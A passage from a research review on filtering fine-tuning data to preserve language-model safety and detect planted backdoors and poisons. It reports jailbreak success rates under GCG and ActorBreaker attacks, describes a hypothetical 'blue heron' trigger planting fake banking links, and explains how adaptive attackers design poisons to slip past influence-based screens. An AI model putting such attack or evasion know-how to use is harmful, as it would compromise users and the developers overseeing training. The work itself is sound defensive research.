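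They tested safety with two attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts it over 500 steps until the model is more likely to comply. The attacker needs access to the model's weights. ActorBreaker needs no such access. It starts with innocent questions about people and things connected to the harmful subject, then moves towards the real request over several turns. The table gives the ASR for GCG followed by the ASR for ActorBreaker, in percent:

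| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| Judge | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| Harm-minus-refusal score | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

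SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every column. The paper claims a reduction of "up to 22%", which is relative. For Qwen, the GCG rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The relative reductions were 20% for the small Llama and 14% for Olmo. The larger Llama had a relative reduction of 40%, but only because its starting rate was low. Its rate fell by 4.7 points, of which removing random examples accounted for 2.0.

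The gains against GCG are large compared with the variation between seeds. The gains against ActorBreaker are smaller, at 3 to 7 points, and less certain. For Qwen and the larger Llama, the gap between SafeTulu and the full dataset is only about 1.5 standard errors. Filtering made the models harder to attack, but even the best ones complied with more than a third of the ActorBreaker attacks.

On six tests, including maths, coding, medicine and instruction following, models trained on SafeTulu usually scored close to models trained on the full dataset. A model can resist attacks by refusing too much, so the team also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Qwen, the rate was 65.1% with SafeTulu and 65.3% with the full dataset. With SafeTulu, the rate fell slightly for both Llamas and rose slightly for Olmo.

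Against GCG, the harm-minus-refusal score beat random removal by 5.7 points for Qwen and 4.7 points for the small Llama. It made little difference elsewhere, and SafeTulu beat it in every column. This is surprising, because subtracting refusals should help. But Reddy and colleagues compared each example with a single average for all harmful answers for that score and with clusters for SafeTulu, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

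All six members of the team list an affiliation with DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They released the filtered dataset, so other researchers can repeat the training.

### How strong the judge was

The comparison with the language-model judge matters most to a company deciding whether to compute gradients. The judge scored each request and its answer together, using whole numbers from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Many examples had the same score, so Reddy and colleagues chose at random among those tied at the cutoff.

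Most of the examples the judge removed were probably picked at random from those tied at a score of 0. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including maths problems, coding tasks and tables. This would happen if almost everything in those parts scored 0 and the judge had to fill the rest of its 20% quota at random from the examples with that score. For that to remove about 15.5% of them, only about 5% of the whole dataset could have scored above 0. Roughly three-quarters of the judge's 20% would then be random picks.

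The team also varied the share of data they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the GCG attack success rate:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the two filters differ by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The judge's results get worse beyond 10%, while the gradient filter's get worse only beyond 20%. The gradient filter's best result is clearly better than the judge's, by 4.7 points. Reddy and colleagues conclude that gradients find a larger pool of damaging examples, and the table supports this. It also suggests that a judge with a modest quota gets much of the benefit, at least on data with little openly harmful content. A larger judge, or one told to look for the kinds of harmless text that weaken safety,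 might do better.

### What the gradient filter removed

The gradient filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of three similar-looking collections of maths problems, while the judge removed about the same share of each. Within each part of the dataset, Reddy and colleagues looked for words that were more common in removed examples than in kept ones. In one maths collection, examples in which a Python program failed with an error were removed 1.71 times as often as the average. In a collection of varied tasks, requests to write a simple Python function were removed 1.74 times as often as the average. The filter also tended to remove word problems solved in short steps of arithmetic and to keep those with explicit algebra.

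They suggest that direct answers may teach the model to comply immediately, and that longer reasoning does so less. The removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 major parts of the dataset, so the difference is not simply one of length. The team stresses that these patterns are only suggestive. One way to test them would be to remove only the examples with Python errors, retrain, and see whether the attack success rate falls.

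Some of the patterns may reflect the target set more than safety. The filter removed English conversations more often than those in other languages, although earlier work had found that fine-tuning on other languages can weaken safety. The team suggests that Tulu 3 may be unusually clean. A simpler explanation is that the unsafe answers in SafeRLHF are in English, so English text has more similar gradients whatever its effect on safety. This would be an example of the format matching that Kim and colleagues described.

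The filter also removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests. It removed a plain refusal to help with sharing illegal pornography but kept a longer refusal that suggested a legal alternative. A similar confusion between refusals and unsafe examples lowered the attribution scores in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues. Here the models still became safer, so removing damaging examples must have helped more than losing any useful refusals hurt. Exempting known refusals from removal would be easy to try and might improve the result.

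### When the harm is less direct

SafeRLHF contains examples of compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that the attacks later tested. Emergent misalignment is a harder case because the behaviour appears on questions unrelated to the training data. For their insecure-code experiment, Reddy and colleagues collected the misaligned models' answers to questions unrelated to code, and used the ones that Claude 5 Opus judged clearly misaligned as the target set. For Mistral, gradients taken after the insecure-code fine-tuning separated insecure from secure code much better than earlier gradients did, but for Qwen they were only slightly better.

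The team then tested whether the target answers had to come from the same model as the gradients. Using Qwen's harmful answers for the misaligned Mistral lowered the AUC only from 0.865 to 0.832, but using Mistral's answers for the misaligned Qwen lowered it from 0.604 to 0.247. At an AUC of 0.247, a secure example outranks an insecure one about three times in four, so a filter would mostly remove secure examples.

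This seems to contradict SafeTulu, where gradients from one small Qwen model worked for the Llama and Olmo families. Reddy and colleagues argue that the link between insecure code and harmful advice is less direct, and so depends more on the model and how far it has been trained. Ordinary loss of safety may be more similar across models.

They also repeated the test with five sizes of Qwen's coding model, none fine-tuned on insecure code. The AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The model that produced SafeTulu was about the size of the smallest of these. A company that screened its weekly conversations with a model that small could probably remove many examples that weaken refusals, but it would do little better than chance on insecure code, even if it already had the harmful answers that training on the code would cause.

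## Finding planted poisons when the bad behaviour is not known

The filters that made models safer all relied on a target set, so somebody had to know in advance what to guard against, and the company may not know that a backdoor exists. Suppose an attacker sends the weekly assistant fifty conversations in which any request containing the words "blue heron" gets a link to a fake banking site. The target set has no such answers, because the developers never thought of them. Testing the updated model on ordinary requests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model misbehaves only when a request contains those two words. An influence score is computed by multiplying a candidate's gradient by a target's gradient, and without a target example of the bad behaviour, the company has only the candidate's gradient.

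Researchers have tried to find poisons without a full target set. Some methods need only one input on which the model has gone wrong, some need a pool of inputs that includes one, and the method that takes the least compute uses only the loss on each training example. Nearly all of them work best on a model that has already trained on the poisons.

### Poisons that the model has learned too well

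Hammoudeh and Lowd studied attacks that make a classifier mislabel particular inputs. Even when they knew which input the attacker was aiming at, standard influence scores often failed to find the poisons. The reason is that the gradient is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}\cdot\frac{\partial o}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $o$ is the model's raw output, before it becomes a probability. The first factor shrinks as the model learns the example. In a yes-or-no classifier, its size is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.6 for one example and 0.999 for another, the factors are 0.4 and 0.001. If the two examples are otherwise alike, the first gets a score 400 times as high. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

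Poisons are especially likely to end up with tiny gradients, even though together they cause the behaviour. They resemble one another and often share a simple feature, so the model soon fits them as a group. In the experiment with handwritten zeros hidden among photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, a model trained without the planted zeros classified new zeros almost at random. After training on them, it labelled every new zero an aeroplane. The planted zeros had clearly caused this, yet the ordinary influence function ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential.

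The correction is to divide every gradient by its length. Applied to TracIn, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,q) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\cos\big(\nabla L(z,\theta_t),\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)\big)$$

The sum runs over checkpoints, with learning rate $\eta_t$ and batch size $b$. It resembles the LESS score without the adjustment for Adam. The target's gradient is largest early in training, so without dividing by its length, a few early checkpoints could dominate the sum.

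A variant called GAS-L divides each layer's gradient by its own length. In one image network, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the weights but made up more than half the size of the target's gradient, so cosine similarity without this step mostly compared those two layers.

### Looking for a heavy upper tail

GAS still needs a target. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method for finding one, called FIT, depends on a difference between ordinary inputs and attacked ones. For an ordinary input, many training examples have a weak influence on the answer and few have a strong one. For an attacked input, a whole group of training examples has an unusually strong influence. FIT looks for such a group in four steps:

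1. Take a pool of inputs and the trained model's own answer to each.
2. For each input, compute the GAS score of every training example and convert it to an anomaly score.
3. Rank the inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest anomaly score, where $\kappa$ is a number the developer chooses.
4. Take the input at the top, remove the training examples with the most anomalous scores for it, and retrain. Repeat until the model no longer gives the wrong answer.

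The anomaly score of training example $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \operatorname{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $v$ is the list of scores for one input and $Q$ measures how spread out they are. To compute $Q$, list the distances between all pairs of scores in increasing order, go about a quarter of the way up the list, and multiply the distance there by 2.22. For normally distributed scores this matches the standard deviation.

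Suppose nine training examples have scores of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 20 and 21, and the last two are poisons. The poisons raise the mean to 4.6 and the standard deviation to about 8.7, so they lie less than two standard deviations above the mean and don't look unusual. But the median is 1 and $Q$ is 4.4, which gives the poisons anomaly scores of 4.3 and 4.5.

Small attacks are harder to detect. With the same numbers and $\kappa = 2$, the input's place in the ranking depends on the second-largest anomaly score, 4.3, which is high. With $\kappa = 3$, it depends on the third-largest, which belongs to a clean example and is only 0.45, so the attacked input looks ordinary. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 would avoid this, but a single clean example can also have a very high score, for instance because it is nearly a copy of the input. Very large attacks are also hard to detect, because poisons that make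 up something like 10% of the data are too common to stand out.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested four published attacks:

- Speech backdoor: a short burst of noise at the start of a recording makes the model hear a spoken digit as the next one up.
- Image backdoor: one or four altered pixels, or a faint noise pattern, make the model mislabel a photograph.
- Text poisoning: sentences edited word by word make a sentiment classifier mislabel one chosen film review.
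- Image poisoning: subtly altered photographs with correct labels make the model mislabel one chosen photograph.

The table gives averages over the versions of each attack. The TracIn and GAS columns show how well each score ranked the poisons when the target was known. The FIT column shows how well FIT ranked the attacked inputs within the pool. The last two columns show what the removal step took out when it started from a known target and used GAS.

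| Attack | Poisons | TracIn AUPRC | GAS AUPRC | FIT AUPRC | Poisons removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 per digit, 3,000 clean recordings | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 150 in 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning | 50 among 67,349 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Image poisoning | 50 in 25,000 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

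The most impressive result is on text, where the poisons made up 0.07% of the data and the model was RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. For six of the eight reviews, GAS ranked all 50 poisons above every clean sentence in every trial. The ordinary influence function's average AUPRC was at most 0.007 on every review. The removal step took out about 13 clean sentences along with the poisons, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. FIT found the attacked review almost equally well for every $\kappa$ from 1 to 25.

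After removal, the attack success rate on the chosen target was 0% in all four cases, which was guaranteed because the procedure removes data until the target's answer changes. The success rate on other inputs with the same trigger is better evidence. It fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor, although the removal started from a single input.

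These results came after training, using checkpoints from the run that included the poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested GAS on the image poisoning attack using only the weights from before fine-tuning. It still worked, with an AUPRC of 0.77 to 0.91, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the full method. But they gave it the attacked photograph and the wrong label. The attack works by making the poisons resemble that photograph inside a pre-trained network, so the two were probably linked before fine-tuning. By contrast, a phrase like "blue heron" has no link to a fake banking site until training creates one.

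### Starting from one affected input

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one input on which the poisoned model is known to go wrong, and tries to find the training examples responsible. A security team might find such an input by deliberately attacking the model, or a monitoring system might detect odd behaviour after release.

Their method compares influence scores before and after a change to that input. For an image classifier, the change consists of giving the image a random other label and applying an ordinary distortion such as blurring or rotation. Write $q$ for the affected input with its wrong answer and $q_j$ for the changed version. The drop in the score of training example $z$ is

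$$I(z,q) - I(z,q_j) = (g_q - g_{q_j})^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The scores of poisons should drop sharply, because poisons support the wrong label and the change removes it. The scores of clean examples should change little or inconsistently. The right-hand side is an ordinary influence score against the difference between two target gradients, the same idea as subtracting the gradient of refusals from that of harmful answers. A clean example's score might still drop sharply once or twice by chance, so the method makes many changes and flags an example only if its score drops in nearly all of them.

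The tests used ResNet-18 image classifiers and three attacks. BadNet puts a small patch in the corner of an image and changes its label. The frequency trigger spreads an almost invisible pattern over the whole image and changes the label. Witches' Brew adds an invisible pattern and leaves the label correct. CIFAR-10 contained 500 poisons among its 50,000 images. CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, contained 125, or 350 for BadNet. The table compares the method with EK-FAC, which supplies the underlying scores:

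| Attack and dataset | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| BadNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
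| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |

After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. Removing the images flagged by EK-FAC achieved this in three of the six. Accuracy on clean images barely fell. Precision is still low. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, the method flagged about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisons, while EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the dataset. Using more affected inputs can improve precision. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, precision for BadNet rose from 49% with one input to 67% with five.

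The method needed to change both the label and the image. When it changed only the label, it still found nearly all the BadNet and frequency-trigger poisons but flagged far more clean images. When it changed only the image, it missed many poisons.

Recall on Witches' Brew was poor, and the AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.38, worse than random. Li and colleagues argue that only a few of these poisons matter. Removing the 19.4% that the method caught ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6% left it fully effective. However, the first removal also took out thousands of wrongly flagged clean images, while the second took out only poisons, so the loss of clean images may have contributed to the difference.

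The team also tried using a known training poison as the target instead of an affected test input. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, this found 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100, it found 84% and stopped the attack. They attribute the CIFAR-10 failure to weak links between individual poisons, which act together on the test input more than on each other. They add that a training poison can serve as the target when the same pattern appears in training and in use, as with BadNet and the frequency trigger.

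For a chat model, the counterpart of a new label would be a different answer to the same request. The company could pair the "blue heron" request with the answer that last week's model gave.

### Inverting the sentiment of a text

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applied a similar comparison to text. The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 training examples and marked those examples as positive, which taught a small version of T5, a Google language model, to treat texts mentioning James Bond as positive.

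The detector scores every training example with EK-FAC, adds words that should invert the text's sentiment, and scores the examples again. An ordinary example's score should change sign, because what helped the model call a text positive now counts against the right answer. A poison should keep its strong score, because it has taught the model to react to the trigger name whatever the rest of the text says. The detector therefore flags strong scores that stay the same, whereas Δ-Influence flags scores that drop. The two rules are compatible because Li's change leaves the trigger and its effect in place, while Δ-Influence removes the wrong label. The paper is inconsistent about whether it inverts the training examples or the test inputs.

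The detector flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisons, compared with 2% in the whole pool. It did only slightly better than picking at random and missed 977 poisons. Li reports that the model's rate of positive answers returned to about its normal level after retraining without the 653 examples. But the attack was already weak. Over 32 test tasks, the share of positive answers was 62.1% after clean fine-tuning and 64.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. Retraining without 653 randomly chosen examples would show whether the scores made any difference.

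Results were better on GSM8K, whose training set has about 7,500 school maths problems. Li poisoned 1% of them so that a coding model with 1.3 billion weights would answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisons, as were 15 of the top 100. After retraining without those 100, the model never produced the phrase. This is surprising, because only about a fifth of the planted poisons had been removed, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

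Li presents the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack, but the sentiment test targeted the 100 inputs with the highest concentration of trigger words, which a developer could pick out only by knowing the trigger. The maths test used the first 100 test problems, so it is closer to the claim. The inversion also depends on the wording of the prefix. For maths problems, putting "What is the opposite of" in front of each question inverted many of the scores, while "Do NOT calculate" only shifted them slightly at random.

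### Removing the examples with the highest loss

A much cheaper filter drops the examples that the model predicts worst. A mislabelled poison should surprise the model, so its loss should be high. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested this against their own James Bond attack, which Li's sentiment test later copied. They hid 100 mislabelled examples in a training set of roughly 5,000 and used a T5-based model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on the suspect data for some number of epochs (passes over the data), ranked the examples by loss, and counted how many they had to drop to remove half the poisons:

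| Epochs of training before measuring the loss | Share of the data to drop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

After six epochs, the filter had to drop slightly more than half the data to remove half the poisons, which is slightly worse than dropping examples at random. By then the model had learned the poisons, so their loss was low. Ordinary influence scores miss poisons for the same reason. Before any training on the data, many clean examples also have a high loss. The filter works best between these two points, but a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisons can't easily tell when that is.

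Wan and colleagues then retrained the model without the 6.3%. The retrained model mislabelled 35.2% of negative texts containing the trigger as positive, compared with 92.8% for the fully poisoned model, and its accuracy on ordinary data fell by 3.0%. Stopping the poisoned training after two epochs weakened the attack more, with 21.4% mislabelled, but accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs.

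Later tests were less favourable. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, planted examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group of people. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisons, and dropped the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as random removal would. They had trained for six epochs, the setting that had already failed for Wan and colleagues, so the test is weak evidence about earlier checkpoints. But Al Mamun and colleagues also suggest that refusals have fairly low loss because safety training has already taught the model to refuse. That explanation would apply at any stage. Li also found no poisons among the 1,000 examples with the highest loss, though a random 1,000 would have contained about 20.

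### Trial training on a copy

A company can use these methods as a screen if it lets a copy of the assistant learn the suspect data first:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on all of this week's candidates, saving checkpoints.
2. Use the copy to look for poisons.
3. Delete the copy, drop the flagged candidates, and run the real update from the original weights.

The high-loss test by Wan and colleagues followed this pattern, since they scored the data with one model and then trained another on what remained. A trial that runs as long as the real update roughly doubles the training cost, before any scoring. The methods also differ in what they need besides the copy:

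| Method | Needs a model trained on the poisons? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GAS | yes, with checkpoints, though one variant used only the starting weights | the affected input and its wrong answer |
| FIT | yes, with checkpoints | a pool of inputs that includes an affected one |
| Δ-Influence | yes | one affected input |
| Sentiment inversion | yes | test inputs and a way to invert them |
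| High-loss filter | no, but it works better after brief training | nothing |

A short trial suits the high-loss filter, which did best after two epochs. But at that point the James Bond trigger worked only about a fifth of the time, so a search for misbehaviour could easily miss it. If the company saves checkpoints, it can measure the loss early in the trial and examine the copy's behaviour at the end.

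Finding an affected input is harder. Ordinary requests won't trigger the backdoor, and nobody has used the copy yet, so there are no complaints to follow up. The candidates' own requests might serve as test inputs. The company can put each one to the copy and run FIT on the answers. If the fifty planted conversations contain "blue heron", the copy's answer to each planted request should show unusually strong influence from the other 49 conversations. Work on Δ-Influence suggests this could succeed when the trigger is the same in training and in use, but would be unreliable for attacks like Witches' Brew. Results could be worse with several attackers in one week, because gradient scores on Llama-2 and Mistral often failed to distinguish one trigger from another.

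There would also be false alarms. If fifty customers ask about the same power cut, their conversations will influence one another strongly too. FIT ranks some input first even in a week without an attack, and its removal step requires knowing that the answer is wrong. Somebody at the company would therefore have to read the top-ranked conversations and decide whether they are an attack. That is still much less work than reading all 10,000, and a link to an unknown banking site repeated fifty times would be easy to recognise.

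An attacker could also send five conversations a week for ten weeks. Each trial would contain only five new poisons, fewer than $\kappa$ if the company had set it to ten. The copy would start each time from weights that had already learned the earlier poisons, so the new ones would also have a lower loss. To catch this, the company would have to keep the conversations and checkpoints from earlier weeks and score them together with the new candidates.

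## Poisons built to have low measured influence

GAS, FIT and Δ-Influence caught poisons from published attacks that were not designed to evade an influence-based filter. An adaptive attacker knows about the screen and designs the data to pass it. There is a good argument that this should be difficult, but it has gaps.

### Why a few poisons should stand out

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that an attacker who can add only a few training examples must make them highly influential, or the model's behaviour won't change. A screen that measures influence accurately should therefore rank those examples near the top.

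TracIn's ideal form, in which the credits of all training examples add up to the total fall in the target loss, gives a rough idea of how far they would stand out. If ordinary examples contribute nothing to the planted behaviour, $m$ poisons must produce the whole fall between them, so their average influence is

$$\bar I = \frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{m}$$

where the two losses are those on the attacker's chosen answer before and after the update. Suppose an attacker wants the weekly assistant to give the fake banking link with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.001. The loss on that answer must fall from 6.9 to 0.7, or by 6.2. With 50 poisons, each accounts for 0.124 on average. If the scores of ordinary conversations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average poison is six standard deviations above them, and a screen would have little trouble finding it.

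An attacker can use three gaps in this argument:

- Measured influence can differ from true influence. The poisons must change the model, but the screen only has an estimate of how much they will change it.
- The attacker can spread the effect over many examples. With 500 poisons, each accounts for only 0.0124. If their scores vary as much as those of ordinary conversations, a poison outranks an ordinary conversation only about two times in three.
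- The defender may score against the wrong behaviour. The loss that falls by 6.2 is the loss on the banking link. A target set of answers about weapons and fraud may show no unusual influence at all.

An attacker who spreads the effect over many examples has to supply more of them. In the example, 500 conversations are 5% of the week's data, and an outsider would need many accounts or a lot of traffic to supply them. Attackers often don't need that many, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisons needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. For large datasets, the more serious gaps in screening are therefore errors in the estimate and a poorly chosen target.

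The tests on insecure code showed that influence estimates can be wrong even without an attacker. An attacker would try to cause the same kind of error deliberately.

### An attacker who knows how the detector works

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their defence against two adaptive attackers. Both knew how GAS and FIT work, the training settings, the clean data and any pre-trained starting weights. The attackers did not know the random seed, which determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any randomly initialised weights.

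The weaker attacker planted a fixed backdoor trigger in photographs and could choose only which photographs to use. It picked ones that GAS scored as uninfluential. GAS still found the poisons with an AUPRC of 0.93, 7% lower than without this selection, even though the attacker was also given the random starting weights.

The stronger attacker changed the images themselves. The team took the image poisoning attack, on which their defence had done worst, and added a penalty for having a high GAS score. GAS depends on the whole training run, and the run depends on the poisons, so the attacker couldn't compute the exact penalty and had to estimate it with a few stand-in models. The table compares the attack with and without the penalty, in otherwise identical set-ups:

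| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC of GAS for finding the poisons, with the attacked photograph known | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUPRC of FIT for finding the attacked photograph | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Average rank of the attacked photograph in FIT's list | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Detection fell by 7% for GAS and 9% for FIT, so the defence still worked. It is less clear how much the penalty weakened the attack. Estimating GAS took so much memory that the team had to use 40 poisons instead of 50 and only four stand-in checkpoints. They report that this smaller set-up lowered the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. A caption in the same paper attributes a 19% decrease to hiding. The four versions of the adapted attack succeeded 76.2%, 57.1%, 38.1% and 81.0% of the time, averaging 63.1%, which is 19% below 77.9%. If 64.3% is the rate for the smaller set-up without the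 penalty, the penalty lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point.

The attacker therefore gained little and probably sacrificed little. This is weak evidence that hiding poisons requires a large sacrifice, because a better estimate of GAS or a stronger penalty might have hidden them more thoroughly. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that their defence would fail against poisons that change the target's label without looking more influential than clean examples. They say that whether an attacker can build such poisons is an empirical question that depends on the data, the model and the target.

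Removal based on GAS also left many poisons behind. It took out only 17.5% to 36% of them in three of the four versions, and 85% in the fourth. The attack on the chosen photograph failed every time, but the procedure guarantees that. In a chat model, the remaining poisons might still affect other requests that contain the trigger.

These results were computed after training, with checkpoints from the run that included the poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd think the poisons are hard to hide because of those checkpoints. They argue that an attacker who simulates training can make the poisons' gradients look harmless at the end of it, but that the gradients must line up with the target's at some point for the attack to work. A method that checks many points in training can detect when they do.

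A screen that uses only the current weights measures influence at one point, before the update begins. An attacker who knew those weights could design poisons that score low there. The company keeps the assistant's weights private, which makes this harder. But if it saved computation by scoring with a small public model, as Reddy and colleagues did, anyone who knew the model and target set could compute the same scores. Scoring examples at several checkpoints of a trial run on a copy of the assistant would also make such poisons harder to design.

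Randomness protects a fine-tuning screen less than it protected these image classifiers. In some of the experiments, the networks started from random weights, so an attacker had to design poisons that would work on average over many possible starting points, whereas fine-tuning has only one starting point.

The team did not adapt its attack on text, partly because that attack works by swapping individual words, which leaves little room to lower the score as well. An attacker who writes whole conversations for a chat assistant has much more freedom. Pan, Jiao, Reddy and their colleagues tested influence-based screens on language models, but the harmful examples they looked for were not written to get low scores, so their results don't show how well such a screen would work against an adaptive attacker.

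### Poisons that look normal one at a time

Older filters have already failed against attackers who planned for them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. Their attacker could add up to 3% extra data and wanted to raise the classifier's overall error rate. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The defender removed the most unusual points before training, using one of five measures:

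- distance from the centre of the point's class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- distance to the point's fifth-nearest neighbour

With these filters in place, the attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Existing attacks that were not designed to evade the filters did not get past them.

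Poisoned points can pass the neighbour filter by clustering together. The filter removes a lone point far from the rest of the data because its fifth-nearest neighbour is distant. If six such points sit in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and the filter keeps them all. Filters that use stable summaries, such as class centres, are harder to evade this way because a few points barely move a centre. To attack these filters, Koh and colleagues treated the cut-off as a constraint and searched for the most damaging points that would still pass.

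They also found that the poisons did not need a high loss under the poisoned model, so the high-loss filter could miss them too. Stronger regularisation penalises large weights and reduces the effect of any single point, but it could make the classifier more vulnerable. It made the small share of poisoned points harder to fit, and those points then did more damage to the classifier's performance on the rest of the data.

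None of the five filters uses influence scores. A group of identical points that gets past the neighbour filter might be easier to find with an influence score, because the copies have the same gradient and all push the model the same way. Unlike a backdoor attack, this attack aims to raise the error on ordinary data, so the defender could use a small set of trusted examples to find the points that make the model worse.

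Influence calculations can also help the attacker. One of the three attacks uses influence functions to estimate how moving a poison would change the test error, so an attacker who knows enough about the model can use the same mathematics as the defender. Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a defence against attacks designed to beat it, since success against simpler attacks can give false confidence. They also assume the attacker knows more than a real one might, because they hold that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

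### Raising scores to get paid

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also studies manipulation of influence scores, but its adversary wants high scores and isn't hiding anything harmful. An AI developer pays data providers according to how much their data contributed to the model. For each validation example, the 100 most influential training examples earn a fixed payment. A dishonest provider makes small changes to real data so that more of it lands in the top 100.

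The provider contributes data in one round after learning something about the previous one, but can't see the developer's exact data, weights or scores. The Shadow Attack assumes that the provider knows what kind of data the developer uses and how training works. The provider trains imitation models and adjusts the data to score well on them. For the Outlier Attack, the provider only needs to be able to query the developer's model. The provider alters each example until the model predicts its label poorly, which tends to raise the example's influence score.

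The paper reports "compensation inflation" of 185% to 643% for the Outlier Attack. These percentages are the provider's share of the payments after the manipulation divided by its share before, so 185% means an increase of 85%. At the top of the range, 100 altered images out of 11,000 raised the provider's share from 0.98% to 6.31%. The Shadow Attack raised the share to between 206% and 456% of its original size. Random changes of the same size had little effect in two of the three image tests and raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25% in the other, so most of the gain came from how the attack chose its changes.

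Most of the tests used image classifiers, but one used a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Replacing some words in 20 of its training examples raised the provider's share from 0.35% to 0.92%. This is an adaptive test of influence scores for a language model, but it tries to raise the scores, while an attacker who wants to pass a safety screen would try to lower them.

The study still matters for screening because it shows that outsiders can change scores substantially with edits that people would hardly notice. Wang and colleagues also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that altering one example and retraining on $n$ examples changes the scores of the others by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. An adjustment planned on this week's model should therefore still work on next week's, as long as most of the training data stays the same. That is more likely when a developer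 retrains on an accumulated dataset than when it fine-tunes only on each week's conversations.

A provider could also interfere with a screen that drops a fixed number of candidates by raising the scores of many harmless conversations, so that the screen drops them instead of poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider a related risk, in which an attacker plants data to make their defence remove too much. They suggest limiting how much the defence can remove and having a person investigate if it would exceed the limit.

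Giving a candidate training example a tiny gradient lowers its influence score, but this is partly self-defeating because the example then also has little effect on the next training step. The attacker gains only if that effect grows later in the update. Cosine scores would probably weaken the Outlier Attack, but Wang and colleagues tested the attack only against influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley.

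### When the adversary trains the model

In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024), the adversary is the party that trains the model. The data stays the same and the scores are calculated honestly, but the adversary trains a slightly different model with nearly the same accuracy, chosen because it gives particular training examples high influence scores. The motive may again be money, since the adversary can work with a data seller.

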